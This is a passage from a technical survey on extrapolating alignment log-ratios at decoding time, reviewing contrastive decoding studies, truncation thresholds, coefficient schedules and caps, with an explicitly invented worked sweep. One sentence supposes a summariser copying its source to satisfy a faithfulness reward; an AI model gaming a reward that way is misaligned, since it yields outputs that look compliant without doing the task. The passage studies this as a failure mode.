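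The second study, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), extended the tests to longer text by having three models describe 500 photographs in detail. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture, so lower is better.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
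|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, τ = 0.1 | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID, τ = 0.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone, τ = 0.1 | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding performed best on all three models. The constraint alone beat both contrastive methods on two models, and on the third it beat VCD but not SID. Since VCD and SID included the same constraint, adding the contrast cancelled most of the constraint's benefit in several of these cases.

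Another control kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random noise of about the same size. On LLaVA, noise matched to VCD scored 51.4 (lower is better) and VCD itself scored 57.2, while noise matched to SID scored 51.5 and SID itself scored 51.8. The constraint alone scored 53.4. Noise has no obvious reason to improve on that, so differences of about two points may be due to chance. Even so, a contrast that carried useful information about the image should have clearly beaten noise.

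Both groups attribute the gains to the constraint pushing sampling towards greedy decoding. At the usual threshold, this is only partly true for long answers. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between sampled and greedy answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaVA, it was 0.339 without the constraint, 0.405 with τ at 0.1, and 0.968 with τ at 1. The text at 0.1 was still very different from greedy text, but the constraint gave more than half of greedy decoding's improvement in the photograph test. Removing very unlikely tokens seems to help even when most of the randomness remains.

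### Does the criticism apply to alignment log-ratios?

The problem with the comparison applies to any method that uses the constraint. If a researcher samples from the tuned model without truncation but applies truncation when extrapolating, a gain of a point or two may come entirely from the truncation rather than from λ. Many of the average gains in *EpiCoDe* were of this size. Isolating the effect of λ requires applying the same truncation rule to the tuned model or using greedy decoding for both.

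Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding at every λ in their added-layer experiments with chat models, so a shift from sampling to greedy decoding cannot explain the higher win rates in those experiments.

Yu, So and Park (2026) ran a similar test in *LoopCD* on tasks with checkable answers. They studied looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times before choosing a token. Their method subtracts a fraction of an early pass's log-probabilities from those of the final pass and uses a τ of 0.1. They tried fractions from 0.1 to 0.3, which correspond to λ values from about 1.1 to 1.4, and compared the results with greedy decoding.

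| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Early pass as reference | Noisy copy as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, GSM8K | 33.21 | 36.62 | 33.36 |
| Huginn, HumanEval | 24.39 | 30.49 | 23.78 |
| Ouro, GSM8K | 78.70 | 81.05 | 77.03 |
| Ouro, HumanEval | 69.50 | 74.39 | 71.95 |

The last column comes from a control in which the reference was the final pass with random noise added to its internal state. The control used the same constraint, and its results mostly stayed close to those of greedy decoding, so the gains in the middle column probably depend on the early pass.

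The advantage may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because Yu and colleagues chose the best of several settings for their own method on each benchmark but kept the noise control's settings fixed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Huginn's gain there is ten more solved. But a single setting gave Huginn 36.39 on GSM8K and 30.49 on HumanEval, almost the same as the best scores, so the choice of settings cannot explain much of the gain on that model. The choice of pass mattered more. With a later pass as the reference, the GSM8K score fell to 32.90, slightly below greedy decoding.

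Greedy decoding is also a poor explanation for the original results with contrastive decoding on stories and articles. In open-ended writing, greedy decoding from an untuned model tends to produce repetitive text. With a 13-billion-parameter expert, it scored 0.05 on MAUVE for stories, compared with 0.94 for contrastive decoding and 0.91 for sampling with a top-p of 0.95. Using the same model as both expert and amateur, which leaves almost nothing to contrast, also gave highly repetitive text. But *Contrastive Decoding* did not test sampling with the constraint alone, so the contrast may not account for all of the lead over top-p sampling.

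They also report that the contrast lowered scores in summarisation. Using a small summariser as the amateur did worse than using an amateur that treats every token as equally likely. With that uniform amateur, the method is an ordinary search for probable text. This fits the image studies, where the most likely answer was usually a good one and the contrast mostly made results worse.

The most important difference is the source of the log-ratio. A noisy image gives a log-ratio that its designers hope will steer the model away from invented objects, but Bendre and colleagues found that it was nearly unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. An alignment log-ratio comes from training on human preferences or checked answers, so it is more likely to carry useful information. This still needs testing for each pair of models, and a comparison with matched noise takes little compute. If extrapolating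 with the real log-ratio does no better than extrapolating with noise, the information in the log-ratio did not cause the gain.

### What truncation cannot fix

Truncation removes tokens that are too unlikely under the tuned model, but it doesn't limit the log-ratios of the tokens that remain. A remaining token can still have a very high log-ratio if the reference model gives it almost no probability.

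Suppose that training raises the chance of opening an answer with "Great" (as in "Great question") from 1 in 10,000 to 8%, while the chance of opening with "The" stays at 70%. With τ at 0.1, the threshold is 7%, so both words pass. "Great" is now 800 times as likely as before, and it overtakes "The" at a λ of about 1.3. At λ = 2, "Great" would be about 91 times as likely as "The". The threshold doesn't prevent this because "Great" is a word the tuned model does sometimes open with, rather than a stray token or an error in the tail. Extrapolation makes it the opening of nearly every answer.

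Raising τ to 0.12 would remove "Great", but only because it was just above the threshold. A habit that the tuned model showed 20% of the time would remain at any τ below about 0.29. Removing it would require a threshold that also removed many good alternatives at other positions.

Length is equally hard to control this way. In the earlier example, training made the model less likely to stop at the end of a paragraph. Stopping and continuing both have probabilities well above any ordinary threshold, so the constraint removes neither, and responses grow with λ as they would without it. A summariser that copies its source to satisfy a faithfulness reward would also keep copying, because each copied word is a likely next token under the tuned model.

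The constraint can let harmful habits through for the same reason. If the tuned model gives a bad continuation a quarter of the probability of the most likely one, a τ of 0.1 treats it as plausible, because the constraint doesn't measure whether a token leads to a good answer.

Bi and colleagues found that too much contrast reduced performance even with the constraint. They tested Llama 2 7B at settings that correspond to λ values of 1.25, 2 and 5. Average scores for following the supplied passage, honesty and safety were all highest at λ = 2. At λ = 5, the score for following the passage had fallen from 78.89 to 70.53, honesty from 46.84 to 44.87 and safety from 89.98 to 85.34. In PromptCD, stronger contrast also raises the effective temperature, which reaches 5 at the highest setting, so added randomness may explain some of the decline where the decoder sampled its answers.

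## Choosing and limiting the coefficient

No value of λ is safe for every pair of models, because the same λ moves the output further when the two models differ more. A developer has to test several values for each pair, and can limit the damage from a high value by restricting where or how strongly it applies.

### Scaling λ to the size of the difference

The decoding rule can also be written as a push added to the tuned model:

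combined logits = tuned logits + (λ − 1) × (tuned logits − reference logits)

If the logit difference halves, doubling λ − 1 keeps the shift beyond the tuned model's logits the same. Goodfire used λ = 1.3 on models that had finished fine-tuning on medical advice, and λ = 21 on a checkpoint 5% of the way through a reinforcement-learning run. That checkpoint had changed very little from its starting point, so its answers were still coherent at λ = 21. Goodfire advises adjusting the coefficient to the size of the logit difference, and lowering it for later checkpoints because the difference grows during training.

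Goodfire gives no formula, but one follows if the difference grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Keeping the push that λ = 21 gives at 5% of the run requires

λ = 1 + 1 / (fraction of the run completed)

This gives a λ of about 4.3 at 30% of the run and 2 at the end. Keeping λ at 21 throughout would make the final push 20 times as large.

*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives a similar inverse relation for a coefficient on an added logit shift. The best coefficient is a measure of how well the shift points towards the correct tokens, divided by essentially the squared size of the shift. Doubling the shift doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, so the coefficient halves. The formula needs known correct answers, which open-ended requests lack, and relies on an approximation that gets worse as the scaled shift grows.

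Lowering the sampling temperature does not make a high λ safe. The temperature divides all the tokens' combined logits by the same number, so their order stays the same. If a stray token is already at the top, a lower temperature makes it even more likely.

### Divergence as a common scale

Measuring how far each λ moves the output from the tuned model would be a more direct way to compare settings, though this is a proposal rather than established practice. At every position, the decoder would compute the KL divergence of the extrapolated probabilities from the tuned ones, then average it over the generated text. The decoder already has both sets of logits, so this takes no further model runs.

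For a small push, the divergence at one position is approximately

(λ − 1)² × d² / 2

where d is the standard deviation of the log-ratio across tokens, weighted by their tuned probabilities. The table shows the λ that gives a divergence of 0.02 for four values of d.

| d | λ for a divergence of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.3 |

The first and last rows match Goodfire's two settings only because their values of d were chosen to match. Goodfire does not report the spread of its log-ratios.

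The approximation can also serve as an alarm. In the four-token example, it works well until the stray token D starts to take over:

| λ | Approximate divergence | Exact divergence | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 4.97 | 0.79 |

A divergence well above the estimate suggests that tokens with very large log-ratios are gaining probability. A few positions could have a very high divergence without raising the average much, so a developer should also check the highest values across positions.

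Text can be unacceptable even when the divergence is low. In the earlier length example, going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 made the average response 50% longer but added only about 0.0004 to the divergence per token. Divergence also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a developer can use it to space out the values to test but not to choose among them.

### Sweep first, then retrain

Liu and colleagues suggest using decoding-time realignment to narrow the search for a KL strength. The developer trains one model at strength β, decodes from it at several λ values on held-out prompts, and retrains only at the most promising values of β/λ. Their summarisation sweep covered six KL strengths with one trained model. An ordinary search would have needed five more training runs.

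Decoding takes twice the time and memory during the sweep, but not afterward, because the retrained model runs alone. Liu and colleagues also tried combining the two models' weights, which avoids the doubling without retraining, but this performed worse than combining logits.

The procedure was tested at λ values up to 10. Retraining does not always reproduce the gain, as the Qwen2.5 7B results showed, so the developer has to evaluate the retrained model too. If the gain is lost, distilling the extrapolated mixture into a student model may preserve more of it.

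A sweep can also favor a value of λ by luck. With 500 prompts and a true win rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 2.2 percentage points. If six settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured win rate would be, on average, nearly 3 points above the true rate. Testing the chosen λ on fresh prompts removes this bias.

### A different coefficient for each token

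A single λ may be too strong at one position and too weak at another. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, choose a new λ at every step when a small pair of models steers a larger one. They assume that fine-tuning would move the large model's probabilities as far as it moved the small model's, and look for the λ that minimises

[ KL(combined ‖ large base) − KL(small tuned ‖ small untuned) ]² + [ KL(large base ‖ combined) − KL(small untuned ‖ small tuned) ]²

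The program tries up to 20 values of λ per token, generally between 0 and 2. This rule already uses divergence as a scale, but measures it from the untuned model rather than the tuned one.

With a 7-billion-parameter pair steering the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the adaptive rule averaged 46.1 on five benchmarks, compared with 44.4 at a fixed λ of 1 and 47.8 for direct fine-tuning of the large model. It also outperformed fixed values of 0.5 and 1.5. Steering was only slightly slower with the adaptive rule, taking 166 seconds for 1,000 test items, compared with 158 at a fixed λ of 1. The fine-tuned large model alone took 60 seconds.

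The search allowed values above 1, but Fan and colleagues did not measure how much the steps that used them contributed. The rule also cannot extrapolate from a tuned model and its own reference. The large base and the small untuned model are then the same, so λ = 1 matches both divergences exactly and the search always returns it.

A developer could instead set a budget for the divergence from the tuned model. Rearranging the approximation above gives

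λ at a position = 1 + the smaller of m and √(2K) / d

where K is the divergence allowed per token and m is an upper limit on λ − 1. With K at 0.02 and m at 1, a position where d is 0.1 gets a λ of 2, and one where d is 1 gets 1.2. Without m, the rule would extrapolate most where the models barely differ and the log-ratio may be mostly rounding error. This rule is another untested proposal. It would prevent large jumps at single positions, but it would also weaken extrapolation wherever training had changed the model most, which may be where the useful changes are.

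### Extrapolating only at uncertain positions

In *Logit Grafting*, 4–13% of generated tokens changed, or 20 to 65 tokens in a 500-token response, mostly at high-entropy positions. A decoder could therefore plausibly extrapolate only at those positions and keep most of the benefit.

Extrapolating at fewer positions reduces the chance of a stray token. In the earlier table of hypothetical tail noise, a 100-token text had a 52% chance of containing a tail token at λ = 2. Extrapolating at only ten of those positions and using λ = 1 elsewhere would reduce that chance to about 20%, close to the 15% for λ = 1 throughout. This assumes that the tail has the same share of the probability at every position, but its share may be larger where the model is uncertain.

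Yu and colleagues tested a selective version on Huginn, a looped language model, with λ at about 1.4. They defined "hard" tokens as those on which the model became confident early and then began to revise its prediction. These tokens usually had high entropy.

| Where the contrast applied | Share of tokens | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (greedy decoding) | 0% | 33.21 |
| Hard tokens | 10.7% | 35.71 |
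| Other tokens | 89.0% | 34.65 |
| Everywhere | 100% | 36.39 |

Extrapolating at about a tenth of the tokens kept nearly four fifths of the gain, but extrapolating at every token worked best. The log-ratio came from two passes of one model, so these proportions may differ when it compares a model before and after alignment.

Mistakes at uncertain positions also do more harm. When Yu and colleagues replaced hard tokens at random, 52.9% of correct GSM8K solutions became wrong, compared with 31.3% when they replaced easy ones. A decoder that applies λ only at uncertain positions still needs a truncation rule, because a stray token matters most there.

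The method also requires a threshold for uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that MTI, a rival method that contrasts two prompts at high-entropy tokens, was sensitive to this threshold. On the Ouro model, MTI raised the MATH-500 score from 50.2 to 54.2 under flexible answer matching, but lowered it from 34.6 to 22.6 under strict matching. The method will probably help little with length, because the model is often uncertain whether to stop or write another paragraph.

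### Delaying or fading the coefficient

Zhang reduced repetition by letting the large model write the first 50 to 200 tokens before adding the small pair's log-ratio. With longer delays, the model returned to its usual short reasoning and accuracy fell. Values of λ above 1 brought no gain even with the delay.

For an aligned chat model, λ should be 1 during the delay. Zhang's large model had no reasoning training to lose at the start, but with a base model and its aligned version, the same schedule would let the base model write the opening. The base model might then comply with a dangerous request before alignment had any effect.

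Fading does the reverse, starting with a high λ and lowering it to 1 as the response continues. A linear version over the first N tokens would be

λ at token t = 1 + (starting λ − 1) × (1 − t/N)

with λ = 1 after token N. This could preserve a change in the opening, such as a clearer refusal, while reducing the later errors that build up in long text. It could also limit length. In the example where the average response has 150 tokens at λ = 1 and 225 at λ = 2, using λ = 2 for the first 100 tokens and λ = 1 afterwards gives an average of 177. The cost is that any improvement the later text needed would be lost. Zhang tested a delay but no fade, and the reduction of λ in *RISE* took place over the course of training rather than within a response.

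### Capping the log-ratio

A cap limits how much any one token can gain from extrapolation. The score of a token becomes

log tuned + (λ − 1) × capped log-ratio

where the cap replaces any log-ratio above c with c, and any below −c with −c. At λ = 1 this still gives the tuned model. With c set to 1, token D in the four-token example has a probability of about 2% at λ = 5, compared with 79% without the cap. D would still overtake A eventually, but at a λ of about 10.9 instead of 4.3.

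The cap also helps in a case where truncation doesn't. In the earlier example of opening words, "Great" became 91 times as likely as "The" at λ = 2. With a cap of 1, "Great" would be only about a third as likely as "The".

The drawback is that the cap treats large intended changes the same as accidental ones. A phrase that training deliberately made a thousand times more likely would gain no more from extrapolation than one it made three times more likely. The largest log-ratios may be the most informative for an auditor searching for rare behaviour, so capping them could hide that behaviour.

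This cap has not been tested directly with an alignment log-ratio and λ above 1. The closest method is a rule in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which compares two small models trained on different data. It bans the *k* tokens that the unwanted model favours most relative to the other, and otherwise leaves the large model's logits unchanged. The rule uses only the ranking of the differences, so one extreme value cannot dominate the result. But it removes tokens outright, whereas a cap would only limit their gain.

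A developer could also cap the total change at each position. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) does this while a student and a teacher model jointly write solutions to hard problems. The decoder keeps only tokens that both models select, which must together hold at least a set share of the student's probability. If they hold a share Z, the divergence from the student is exactly −log Z, so a minimum share of 50% limits it to 0.69. When no permitted set meets the minimum, the decoder uses the student alone for that step. The final version does no further reweighting, so it does not test extrapolation.

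The same idea would work with λ. The divergence from the tuned model never falls as λ rises above 1, so a program can search at each position for the highest λ that keeps the divergence within the limit. In the four-token example, a limit of 0.35 would hold λ to about 3. The search needs only arithmetic on existing logits, but finding a safe limit would still require experiments.

### A worked sweep

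The following numbers are invented. A developer decodes a chat model with a KL strength of 0.1 at six values of λ on 800 held-out prompts. A judge compares each answer with the tuned model's answer, so λ = 1 has a win rate of 50% by definition. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that have already appeared in the same response.

| λ | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Repetition | Average length in tokens | Divergence per token |
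|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 300 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 54.0% | 53.0% | 1.9% | 325 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 2.2% | 360 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 3.5% | 450 | 0.065 |
| 2.5 | 63.0% | 49.0% | 6.5% | 590 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 57.0% | 41.0% | 14.0% | 800 | 0.60 |

The ordinary win rate is highest at λ = 2.5, where answers are nearly twice as long as the tuned model's and repetition has more than tripled. The length-controlled win rate is highest at 1.5 and is below parity by 2.5. Repetition is lowest at 1.25. A developer who wanted to keep the tuned model's response length would stay at 1.

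The divergence is another reason to avoid the two highest values. If it had kept growing with the square of λ − 1, it would have been about 0.14 at λ = 2.5 and 0.26 at λ = 3. The figures in the table are larger, which suggests that a few tokens with extreme log-ratios have begun to dominate.

Suppose the developer had decided before the sweep that repetition must stay below 3% and that answers may grow by at most a quarter, to 375 tokens. Those limits leave λ = 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The best length-controlled win rate is at λ = 1.5, but it leads λ = 1.25 by 1.5 points, and the standard error with 800 prompts is about 1.8. A cautious developer would choose the smallest λ within one standard error of the best, which is 1.25.

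The next step is to compare λ = 1.25 with λ = 1 on fresh prompts, including mathematics problems and follow-up questions, where extrapolation has lowered scores even as win rates rose. If the gain holds, the developer can retrain at a KL strength of 0.08 and check whether the new model keeps the gain without running the second model at decoding time.
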